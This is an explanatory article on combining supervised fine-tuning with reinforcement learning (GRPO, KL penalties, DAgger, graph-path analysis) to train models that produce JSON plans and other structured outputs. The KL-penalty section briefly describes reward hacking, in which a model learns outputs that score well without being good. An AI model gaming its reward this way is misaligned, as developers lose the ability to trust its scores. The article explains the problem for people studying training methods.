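# Why Reinforcement Learning Is Added to Supervised Fine-Tuning for Structured Outputs

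## What is a structured output, and how is a model trained to produce one?

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Much of that text now goes to other programs, which accept only the form they expect. A structured output must satisfy formal rules of syntax and meaning. Examples include a plan of actions, a JSON object (JSON is a common notation for lists and labelled fields), a database query, and a program that draws a chart. Developers usually train a model to produce these outputs in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to copy correct examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The RL stage is slow because the model must write a whole attempt before it can be scored, so it matters whether RL adds something that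 more or better examples would not.

### Correct form and correct content

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the first train from Lyon to Turin on 3 March and to send Ana its departure time. The assistant has two tools, and a correct plan might look like this:

```json
[
  {"step": 1, "tool": "find_first_train",
   "args": {"from": "Lyon", "to": "Turin", "date": "2027-03-03"}},
  {"step": 2, "tool": "send_message",
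   "args": {"to": "Ana", "text": "step1.departure"}}
]
```

If the final bracket is missing, the text does not parse, meaning that no JSON reader can turn it into data. If the date field contains "3 March", the text parses but breaks the schema, the machine-readable rules that define which tools exist, which fields each one needs and what kind of value each field may hold. If Lyon and Turin are swapped, the text parses and follows the schema, but Ana gets the time of a train going the wrong way. Database queries fail at the same three levels. A query can be ungrammatical, name a column that does not exist, or run and return the wrong rows.

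A verifier is a program that checks an output by rule or by running it. Parsing and schema checks take little compute. Checking that the output does its job requires either a reference output, which is the one correct output that a dataset pairs with an input, or an environment in which the plan or query can run.

Models fail at all three levels, though less and less at the first two. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 schemas and checked parsing first, then the schema, then any special instructions for individual fields. GPT-4o's outputs failed to parse 8% of the time and broke the schema another 13% of the time. For the small open model MiniCPM-3 4B, parsing failures alone reached 36%. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to extract facts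 from documents into JSON. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, passed both the parsing and schema checks 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of the individual values exactly right. The two studies' numbers do not measure a year's progress, because the second used much simpler schemas. One typical error was to list an occupation as "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist". Some of the gap comes from strict marking, since "United States" in place of "American" scores zero. But even under a softer score that credits overlapping words, GPT-5.4 reaches only 86.9%.

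### Securing the form without training

Constrained decoding enforces the form while the model writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the decoder sets the probability to zero for any token that would break the grammar and rescales the rest. In the train example, once the model has written the opening quotation mark of the "tool" value, only the two tool names remain possible. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer this as a "structured output" mode, but that each supports only part of the JSON Schema language and all three failed on a schema with 369 fields.

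The technique does little to make the content correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls. Llama and Mistral models that already wrote valid calls gained no accuracy, while Qwen3-8B gained 15.5 points in valid format and 5.5 in correct calls. On reasoning questions, *The Format Tax* (2026) found that grammar constraints raised format validity from 55.7% to 92.2%, but the share of correct answers fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Researchers dispute whether the constraint itself causes such small losses. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that masking cannot lower the probability of a correct answer that the grammar allows, provided the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same. They attribute most of the reported harm to differences in prompts and formats.

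*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports a case similar to the train plan, in which the task called for a web search followed by an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search, with or without constraints, because a single call was enough to satisfy the schema. With constraints, Llama-3.2-1B produced both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Getting the form right is mostly a solved problem for schemas of moderate size, so the interesting question is mostly how training affects the content.

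### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT takes an input x and its reference output y, a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this loss small:

```
L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ( y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1} )
```

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next reference token, given the input and the reference tokens before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. For agents that call tools, the transcript also contains text the model did not write. *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think* (2026), which trains a video-analysis agent, restricts the sum to the model's own reasoning, tool calls and answers.

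The loss measures how closely the model matches one particular text, token by token, and doesn't depend on what happens when the plan runs. For example, the loss goes up if the model gives high probability to writing the destination before the origin, even though the plan would work just as well. It goes up by a similar amount if the model gives high probability to swapping the two cities, which would make the plan fail.

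The main advantage of supervised fine-tuning is that the model learns from every token in the reference output. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the loss fell smoothly from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 steps. If those figures are averages per token, as is usual, the typical probability of a reference token rose from about 0.28 to about 0.74. Verma still recommends checking what the model writes unaided, because a model can predict the next token well when given the correct preceding text but produce malformed text when continuing from its own.

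### The objective of reinforcement learning

RL drops the reference text from the objective and puts a score in its place:

```
maximise   E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ),   with y sampled from π_θ
```

Here π_θ is the model in training, which RL researchers call the policy, and r(x, y) is the reward for output y on input x. The first term is the average reward of outputs that the model itself generates. The reward may depend on how an output compares with a reference, or only on what the output achieves. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists the usual checks: matching a known answer, running code against tests, and checking that the output follows a formatting rule.

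The second term penalizes the model for drifting from π_ref, a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one RL started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the model's own outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to outputs. With β at 0.1, an output that has become ten times as likely as it was under π_ref contributes 0.23 to the penalty, compared with a reward of 1 for success. The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which a model learns outputs that score well without being good. Mroueh cites earlier work that found such hacking when the penalty was weak, even though the rewards came from simple rule checks.

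The weight of the KL penalty, β, varies a lot between papers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set it to 0.04, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) left the penalty out.

### GRPO, step by step

A reward of 0.7 is hard to interpret without the model's usual score on that input. Older methods trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict that score. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al.) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which instead compares several attempts at the same input.

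The current model generates four rollouts, or complete outputs, for the train request. A verifier runs each plan and scores it 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

| Rollout | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The plan works | 1 | 1.73 |
| B | Missing bracket | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Date in the wrong format | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Cities swapped | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4, or 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation: 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for A, and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each of the others. (This follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the size of the group. Software that divides by one less than the size gets 1.5 and −0.5.)

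The update then raises the probability of every token in A and lowers the probability of every token in B, C and D. It clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the model sampled it, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2. For a token sampled at probability 0.30, the objective stops rewarding increases above 0.36 if the token is in A, or decreases below 0.24 if it is in B. Clipping limits how much one unrepresentative batch can change the model.

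All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so training lowers the probability of the correct second step in D along with that of the swapped cities. B also gets the same score as D, even though no program can read B and D is only two words from being right. Partial-credit rewards are designed to score such failures differently.

For pass-or-fail rewards, Mroueh shows that the advantages depend only on the success rate p. The advantage is √((1−p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1−p)) for a failure. At p = 0.25 these are the 1.73 and −0.58 above, and at p = 0.75 they are 0.58 and −1.73. GRPO therefore gives the rarer outcome the larger advantage in magnitude, and early in training the rarer outcome is success.

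*DeepSeekMath* also presents SFT and GRPO as more similar than their formulas suggest. Both adjust the log-probabilities of tokens. SFT takes its outputs from a dataset and gives every token a weight of 1. GRPO samples outputs from the current model and weights their tokens by how well each output did, with negative weights for failures.

### Why supervised training usually comes first

If all four rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group's rewards. How often this happens depends on the model's starting success rate. *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16 outputs per question. With that group size, all 16 outputs fail about 98% of the time if the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and about 3% of the time if it succeeds once in five.

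Strict formats make the first situation likely, because a model that has never seen the tool syntax fails whichever tool it chooses. The usual remedy is a warm start, a short SFT stage that makes the model's outputs well formed enough for RL to score. *ReasonSTL* (2026), which trains a model to translate English into formal logic, uses a single SFT pass over its examples to make readable JSON and valid tool calls more likely. Verma's search agent at first wrote malformed queries, all of which failed the format check in the same way. After SFT on a few hundred good examples, some attempts passed and others failed, so RL could learn from the difference.

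*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gives the clearest comparison. It trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with GRPO on tasks that take several tool calls. The reward fell towards zero and stayed there when training started from the released model, but climbed steadily when it started from an SFT checkpoint. The video agent of *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think* also collapsed under direct RL, because it hardly ever called its tool. In chemistry tool use, *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) managed to train without an SFT warm start, though slowly, and found that the warm start contributed at least as much as RL alone. Any claim about what RL contributes should therefore account for the part of the model's score that comes from SFT.

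RL needs some successes to learn from, and SFT is only one way to get them. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) deliberately left out SFT. It tested a small model on finding a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded, and training it with four RL methods, three of them designed for sparse rewards, left its success rate at zero. All four methods worked on a graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model started at about 20%. Adding graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training data allowed plain RL to solve the large graph, but adding other easy graphs, with only two branches or with very short ones, did not help.

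The same explanation fits DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL without SFT. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It did not need a warm start because it already solved about one problem in six before RL. Its successor, DeepSeek-R1, began with SFT on thousands of examples, mainly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. It then went through RL, a second round of SFT and a second round of RL.

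A warm start can also do harm. *ASTER* (2026) started from the same Qwen model as *When Lower Privileges Suffice* and varied only the SFT data used before RL. RL without SFT did not collapse this time, but the model came to use its tools as little as possible. Two of the SFT datasets consisted mostly of short examples with few tool calls. Models trained on these made shallow checks during RL and ended up no better than the model that had skipped SFT.

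## Why can imitating reference outputs stop improving?

The usual case for adding RL starts from the claim that SFT plateaus, meaning that after some number of demonstrations or epochs (passes through the data), further copying brings little or no gain. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) describes SFT as copying behaviour that people like without modelling the goal behind it. That description covers at least five separate arguments for a plateau. Papers often don't distinguish between them, although they lead to different predictions and some are weaker than they look.

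### Token accuracy and whole-output success

A plan works or fails as a whole, but the SFT loss adds up a separate penalty for each token. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all n tokens right with probability pⁿ. For a plan of 200 tokens, that is 13% at p = 0.99 and 82% at p = 0.999. The average loss per token is about 0.010 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, a difference that is hard to see on a training curve that starts above 1.

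The same formula gives ln(s) / ln(p) as the longest output, in tokens, that a model can finish without error with probability s. At s = 0.5, that is 69 tokens for the first model and about 690 for the second. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that once accuracy per step is high, small gains make much longer tasks possible. Success should therefore climb steeply even when the loss curve looks flat. So the argument explains why a model with excellent token accuracy may write few working plans, but it does not by itself explain why progress would stop.

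Summed over tokens, the SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the whole reference, so it reaches zero only when the model writes the reference every time, which also gives a perfect success rate. But when a model is too small to learn everything, the version with the lowest loss may not be the one that succeeds most often. Suppose one version writes the reference with probability 0.5 on each of two inputs, and another does so with probability 0.95 on the first input and 0.15 on the second. The first version has the lower total loss (1.39 against 1.95), but the second succeeds more often (55% against 50%). SFT would therefore lead to the first version, while training on success would lead to the second.

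Independence is a simplification, partly because most tokens in a structured output are nearly certain. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, replace the single error rate with two:

```
P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)
```

k is the number of key tokens, the ones that depend on distant context. In the studies that Arbuzov and colleagues review, these make up 5% to 10% of a text. Concentrating the errors on a few tokens doesn't by itself make a whole plan more likely to be right. If 20 of a plan's 200 tokens are key, each is right 90% of the time, and the others are always right, average accuracy is 99% but the whole plan is right only 12% of the time. Their model predicts that reliability falls more slowly with length because it assumes that k grows more slowly than n, so a longer text needs few extra decisions. That may hold for prose, but each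 new step in a plan requires choosing a tool and its arguments, so k probably grows in proportion to length. Arbuzov and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

Errors also cluster, which probably matters more for plans. A model that puts Turin in the "from" field of the train plan will probably put Lyon in the "to" field, so one misunderstanding produces two wrong values. If one plan in ten contains 20 wrong tokens and the others contain none, token accuracy is again 99%, but 90% of the plans work.

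### Boilerplate and decisive values

Brackets, quotation marks and field names make up most of a JSON plan, and each of their tokens has the same weight in the loss as a token in a city's name. In an 80-token plan, eight tokens might carry the values that matter. If the model initially gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, the other 72 tokens account for 90% of the loss.

This imbalance largely corrects itself, because a token the model has learned adds almost nothing to the loss. Once the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to each boilerplate token and 0.7 to each of the eight values, the values account for 98% of the remaining loss. The average loss is then 0.037 per token, low enough to suggest that training is finished, yet the model gets all eight values right only 6% of the time. Equal weighting is therefore a good reason to distrust the loss curve, but experiments are needed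 to show whether it also harms the model.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, found evidence that it does. To tell the two sorts of token apart, they took 1% of a tool-use dataset, shuffled the outputs among the inputs, and fine-tuned a model on the mismatched pairs. Boilerplate became easier to predict, because it is the same whatever the input. Tokens that depend on the input did not. They then trained on the real data and gave more weight to whichever group had the higher loss at the time. As a baseline, they also tried picking out the format tokens with handwritten patterns and giving them a fixed weight. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

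| Benchmark | Compared with the training data | Plain SFT | Handwritten patterns | Shuffle method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | Similar tasks | 89.3 | 82.1 | 89.4 |
| StableToolBench | Similar tasks | 48.5 | 42.3 | 50.4 |
| T-eval | New tasks | 64.2 | 58.6 | 68.3 |
| Nexus | New tasks | 19.5 | 14.3 | 32.0 |

Reweighting helped very little on the function-calling benchmark but a great deal on Nexus, which tests nested calls to unfamiliar tools. The handwritten patterns did worse than plain SFT everywhere. They still did badly when Ye and colleagues combined them with the adaptive weights, so the problem seems to be how the patterns sort tokens. A pattern for brackets and field names misses other boilerplate, such as the stock phrase "Based on the user's request".

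These results aren't evidence for RL, because the successful remedy is still supervised training. But GRPO has a related property. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if all four rollouts open with the same tokens and are about equally long, the pushes up and down on those tokens cancel. The update then reflects the differences between the rollouts that worked and the ones that failed.

Some researchers divide the work between SFT and RL for this reason. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason in rounds, writing a summary after each one to use in the next. They used SFT to teach the model to write valid rounds and summaries, and RL to teach it when to summarise and what to keep, since a bad early summary can ruin everything after it. They report a 21% improvement in accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. However, the improvement over ordinary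 RL without summaries was 9%, so better decisions about summaries can explain only part of the 21%.

### One reference, many valid outputs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to add a trip to the calendar and to tell Ana about it. The two steps don't depend on each other, so either can go first. The dataset happens to record the calendar step first. Compare two models:

| Model | Calendar first | Message first | Broken plan | SFT loss | Plans that work |
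|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 90% | 0% | 2.30 | 100% |
| Q | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |

The loss depends only on the first column, so training P further would move probability from one valid order to the other and gain nothing. A developer who trained on the loss alone would choose Q.

If the dataset records the two orders at random, the lowest possible loss on that choice is 0.69, however long the model trains. With five independent steps, there are 120 valid orders and the lowest possible loss is 4.79. The randomness also limits the share of exact matches. Neither limit has to reduce the number of working plans, because a model that has learned all 120 orders, or just one of them, can produce a working plan every time. Penalising valid alternatives does harm only when the model uses capacity to predict arbitrary choices, or when an unrecorded alternative would have been easier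 for it to get right.

Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) named this problem program aliasing in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*. They trained small networks to write programs in Karel, a teaching language that moves a robot around a grid, from pictures of the grid before and after. In one of their examples, a program can either repeat a block four times or repeat it until the robot finds a marker, and both versions are valid. After training on a million examples, the supervised network solved 71.9% of the test tasks, but only 39.9% of its programs matched the reference exactly, so it found a valid alternative on about a third of the tasks. RL with a reward for correct behaviour then raised the success rate to 75.7%, while exact matches fell to 8.2%.

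That is the pattern the argument predicts, but the gain is modest. A larger supervised network gained 1.8 points without RL, and increasing the training examples from 10,000 to a million had added 59. A standard RL method that samples programs at random lowered the success rate to 68.4%. The version that reached 75.7% trained with the same kind of search that picks the final program at test time, which probably accounts for some of its advantage. With 10,000 examples, RL doubled the success rate from 12.6% to 25.3%, but exact matches also doubled, so freedom to depart from the reference can't be the main explanation for that gain.

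Training can also credit every valid output without RL. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, discuss maximum marginal likelihood, which raises the total probability of all programs that return the right result. They are concerned about programs that are right by coincidence. If a user asks for the first train, a plan that looks up the cheapest train will pass the check on any day when the cheapest train is also the first. RL with the same check has the same weakness, whereas a reference plan at least shows the intended method.

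### Errors that compound

SFT trains the model to continue prefixes from the reference outputs, but in use the model continues its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose the model leaves the date out of a search for trains. No reference plan contains such a search, so training hasn't shown the model whether to add a second search, ask the user or carry on as usual.

The theory comes from imitation learning, the study of machines that learn tasks from demonstrations. It treats each token as an action and everything written so far as the state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give two bounds, which build on earlier work by Ross and Bagnell:

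```
low error on the demonstrator's states:   J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε
low error on the learner's own states:    J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε
```

J is the expected total cost over T steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, and ε is the probability of a wrong action on the states in question. In the second bound, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The first bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T later ones. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the first bound allows four extra mistakes. The second allows 0.2 if the demonstrator can recover at once (u = 1), but no fewer than the first if a single mistake ruins all the steps that follow. The paper cites a sequence-prediction problem where mistakes do compound in this way, and the same 1% error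 rate leads to about 1.9 mistakes in 20 steps.

To get the better bound, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which works as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations and train a first model on them.
2. Let the model act, and record the states it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

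After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the best model in DAgger's sequence satisfies the linear bound, up to a constant. Applying DAgger to a language model means asking a person or a stronger model to continue a half-written plan that already contains an error. A fixed dataset can't supply these continuations on request. RL also trains on the model's own prefixes and needs only a scorer, but a low score doesn't provide the right next action, as DAgger's demonstrator does.

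How much of this applies to SFT is in dispute. If the only score is pass or fail, the first mistake sinks the plan and later mistakes cost nothing more, so the quadratic bound is already too pessimistic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, go further. They analyse the loss that SFT uses, for a model that applies the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Leaving out constants and a factor for the size of the model class, the gap between the demonstrator and a learner with n demonstrations is at most:

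| Scoring | Older analysis | Foster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole output | T / n | 1 / n |
| A score at every step | T² / n | T / n |

Their proof counts outputs with at least one disagreement, whereas older proofs counted wrong steps. Up to the first disagreement, the learner and the demonstrator have written the same prefix, so the count is the same whichever one's prefixes are used. The log loss controls the probability of whole outputs, so it controls this count directly. This is consistent with the 13% calculated earlier because a longer demonstration contains more tokens to learn from, so under these conditions accuracy per token rises with length and offsets the larger number of chances to fail. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on these rates across all problems. Interaction can still help on particular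 problems, for instance where the demonstrator's first move is hard to copy but a wrong first move is easy to correct.

The table assumes a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state. If the demonstrator varies, the gap may shrink only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The slower term in the formula depends on how much the demonstrator's choices differ in how well they turn out. If the calendar and message steps work equally well in either order, that term vanishes, which is another reason to think that harmless variety in the references does limited damage.

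In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer tasks were no harder to imitate. In the test closest to structured outputs, however, a small transformer had to close nested brackets in the right order, as a JSON writer must, and its error grew with the length of the sequence. Foster and colleagues' explanation is that longer bracket sequences need a more complex model. Their guarantee applies only if the learner can represent the demonstrator exactly.

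Small models that learn from the plans of much larger ones may well fail that requirement. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that in this case the error again depends on output length. They measure error as the distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole outputs. If the best model the learner can represent is at distance 0.001 from the demonstrator, next-token training on outputs of 200 tokens can end up at a distance of around 0.2, and more data doesn't remove the excess. They prove that any training objective that sums losses over tokens can have this problem, including those that DAgger-style methods use. Better estimators exist in principle, but for one simple class of models they show that finding a much better solution is computationally hard. This is the clearest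 theoretical reason here for SFT to stop improving, but it concerns how well a model can copy a demonstrator, so it doesn't imply that RL would do better.

Experiments suggest that compounding errors matter most when data is scarce. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines why robots that learn from demonstrations often do better when they carry out several actions before looking again. Countermeasures against compounding errors, such as a variant of DAgger, changed the results only modestly, although they should have made frequent looking the best choice if compounding were the main reason. Compounding played a significant role only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations.

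Language models also become more likely to make errors after they have made one. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers and asked them, turn after turn, to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, yet within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for that many runs to contain an error. When the researchers edited the conversation history so that every earlier answer was correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models became, and larger models were no less susceptible. *LEAD* (2026) makes a similar point about long puzzles, where larger models are more accurate at each step but their errors still compound.

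Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their RL training may be the reason. Another possible reason is that they drop their earlier reasoning from the history and work out each turn afresh, since Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history helped ordinary models too. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

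According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, models' self-correction is unreliable without outside feedback and sometimes lowers accuracy. The survey cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model, which made far fewer errors, corrected only 16.7%. A strict format makes correction harder because JSON has no way to mark an earlier field as wrong, so the model has to find the mistake in its reasoning, before it writes the plan.

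### The demonstrator as a ceiling

A model that copies a demonstrator perfectly succeeds exactly as often as the demonstrator does. Similarly, the guarantees of Foster and colleagues limit how far the learner falls short of the demonstrator, who may perform poorly. In *Neural Program Synthesis By Self-Learning* (2019), for example, the training programs come from a crude automatic program writer, which may add 4 and then subtract 3 instead of adding 1. A model that imitates these programs learns the same unnecessary steps, so the paper uses imitation only to give the model a stable start and then applies RL.

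Filtering can raise this ceiling. Suppose a demonstrator's plans work 70% of the time, and a developer runs them all and keeps only those that work. If the failures were random slips, the remaining data covers every kind of input, and a perfect imitator succeeds every time. But if the demonstrator always fails on the same 30% of inputs, filtering removes those inputs from the data, and the model learns nothing about them. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study by Costello and colleagues (2025) in which a model trained repeatedly on its own solutions, after the researchers removed the wrong ones, and became more accurate on its first attempt. The model surpassed its demonstrator, which was its own earlier version. This method is close to RL because it samples outputs, checks them and reinforces the successes.

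Varied demonstrators can have a similar effect without any filter. Suppose many people write plans with ten decisions each, and each person gets every decision right 90% of the time but makes different mistakes from the others. Only 35% of their plans are entirely correct. A model that learns to imitate them gives each correct choice a probability of 0.9. It makes all ten decisions correctly if the decoder always takes the most likely option, but only 35% of its plans are entirely correct if the decoder samples according to these probabilities. The advantage disappears when everyone makes the same mistake, such as writing the date in a format that the tool rejects.

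Indirect evidence suggests that slips of the first kind are common, at least in a model's own outputs. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 17.9-point gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from sampling several solutions and taking the majority answer. Voting helps when the samples fail in different ways, but not when the model lacks a fact, because then every sample fails in the same way. So the demonstrators set a firm limit on imitation only where they share a mistake or where none of them can handle the input. Even in those cases, RL needs the model to produce a better output at least occasionally.

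### Three kinds of plateau

A plateau in training accuracy means the model still fails to reproduce some of the references it was trained on. A large enough network can usually memorise them, so the likely causes are that the model is too small or that some inputs have more than one valid output. In the second case, exact matches level off even though the plans may work. Running the plans shows which cause applies. Neither compounding errors nor the demonstrator ceiling predicts this plateau, because the model is given prefixes from the references and scored against them.

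On new inputs of the same kind, small errors per token add up, the model has to continue from its own prefixes, and the demonstrators' shared mistakes lower its accuracy. Much of what looks like a plateau may be slow progress. Under the conditions of Foster and colleagues, the gap between the model and the demonstrator keeps shrinking as demonstrations accumulate, and the supervised Karel network improved from 12.6% to 71.9% with a hundred times more data. Progress stops altogether only if the model cannot represent the demonstrator or has already reached the demonstrator's level. For chart-drawing code, researchers have measured a plateau that persists at 2.8 million examples, which is hard to explain by the number of examples alone.

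Transfer to new kinds of input, such as tools or schemas absent from the training data, can stall while the other two accuracies look excellent. A model that has learned the usual phrases and tool combinations does well until the combinations change. Ye and colleagues found that reweighting gained only 0.1 points on the function-calling benchmark but 12.5 on Nexus, so testing on the first alone would have hidden almost all of the benefit. A theorem that SFT on plans copies co-occurrence counts from its training data suggests the same weakness. The guarantees of Foster and colleagues don't apply here, because they assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training inputs.

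## How can exploration teach plans that the demonstrations lack?

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the source of the theorem about co-occurrence counts, attributes RL's advantage over SFT mainly to exploration. During RL, the model sometimes writes a valid plan that no demonstration contained. The verifier accepts it, and the update makes the model more likely to write it again. The paper models planning as finding a path through a graph, which makes it possible to prove what each training method converges to.

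### Plans as paths in a graph

A node in the graph is a state of the task, an edge is an action leading from one state to another, and a plan is a path from a start node to a target node. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about restacking blocks, each arrangement is a node and each legal move is an edge. For an assistant that uses tools, each node can be a tool, with an edge wherever one tool can follow another.

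The model reads the start and the target, then writes the path one node at a time. The prompt doesn't contain the graph, so the model must learn the edges from its training paths. Each test task is a new pair of start and target in the same graph. This resembles a new request to familiar tools, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar tools.

The central assumption is that the probabilities for the next node depend only on the target and the current node. The model then amounts to a table in which each row holds the next-node probabilities for one combination of target and current node. The assumption is reasonable because a planner that knows the graph needs nothing else to choose a valid step. Wang and colleagues also looked at the attention weights of trained transformers, which indicate how strongly each earlier token feeds into a prediction. In models with one and two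 layers, most of the weight fell on the target and the current node.

### What SFT learns from the demonstrations

Let N(i, j, k) be the number of times in the demonstrations that the target is i, the current node is j and the next node is k. Theorem 3.1 of the paper gives the probabilities at which the SFT loss is lowest:

```
P(next = k | target i, current j) = N(i, j, k) / Σ_k' N(i, j, k')
```

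Each row of the table contributes its own term to the loss, and that term is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the recorded frequencies. If the demonstrations never continue from j towards i, the corresponding row has no effect on the loss, so SFT can leave any probabilities there.

Suppose the graph has the edges A→B, B→D, A→C and C→D, so A-B-D and A-C-D are both valid plans for getting from A to D. The dataset contains ten demonstrations with target D, all of them A-B-D.

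| Target | Current node | Recorded next nodes | SFT optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | A | B ten times, C never | B with probability 1 |
| D | B | D ten times | D with probability 1 |
| D | C | none | anything |

The model gets from A to D every time, but it has learned nothing about getting from C to D, even though that takes a single step. If F is another node that follows D, a demonstration of C-D-F wouldn't help, because it fills the row for target F rather than the row for target D.

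Real transformers don't keep the rows so separate. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, an earlier paper from much of the same team, analysed a simplified one-layer transformer that scores each next node with a sum of two learned numbers:

```
score(k) = M[current, k] + V[target, k]
```

During training, M comes to record which nodes follow the current one, and V which nodes lie on the way to the target. Training on the path C-D-F raises this model's score for D after C whatever the target, so it can solve some pairs that were not in its training data.

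However, V has systematic gaps. Training keeps lowering V[i, k] if the demonstrations towards i never step onto k. In the example, A appears only as a starting point on the way to D, so V[D, A] keeps falling even though A leads to D. If we add a node E and a demonstration of E-A, the two demonstrations can be joined into a valid plan, E-A-B-D. But when the transformer chooses a first step from E towards D, M gives A a high score, V gives B a high score, and no node scores highly on both. In experiments on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, *ALPINE* found much lower accuracy in most cases where the model had to join segments like this. Using six layers and six attention heads did not remove the problem.

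### How RL fills the empty rows

Policy gradient is the family of RL methods that includes GRPO. In its simplest form, it raises the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to its reward. If the reward is 1 for a valid path and 0 for anything else, and there is no KL penalty, failures drop out of the loss and every success counts once. The loss is then exactly the SFT loss on the correct paths that the model has just generated (Theorem 4.1). Unlike in ordinary SFT, the data changes as the model does. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) also describes basic policy gradient as imitation of a model's own successes, with fresh samples after every step.

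Suppose that during RL on the task from A to D, the model happens to write A-C-D. The verifier accepts it, and the update adds an entry for C to the row used at A when the target is D. It also adds an entry for D to the row used at C for the same target, a row the demonstrations had left empty. The model has begun to learn the task from C to D, which appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the RL prompts.

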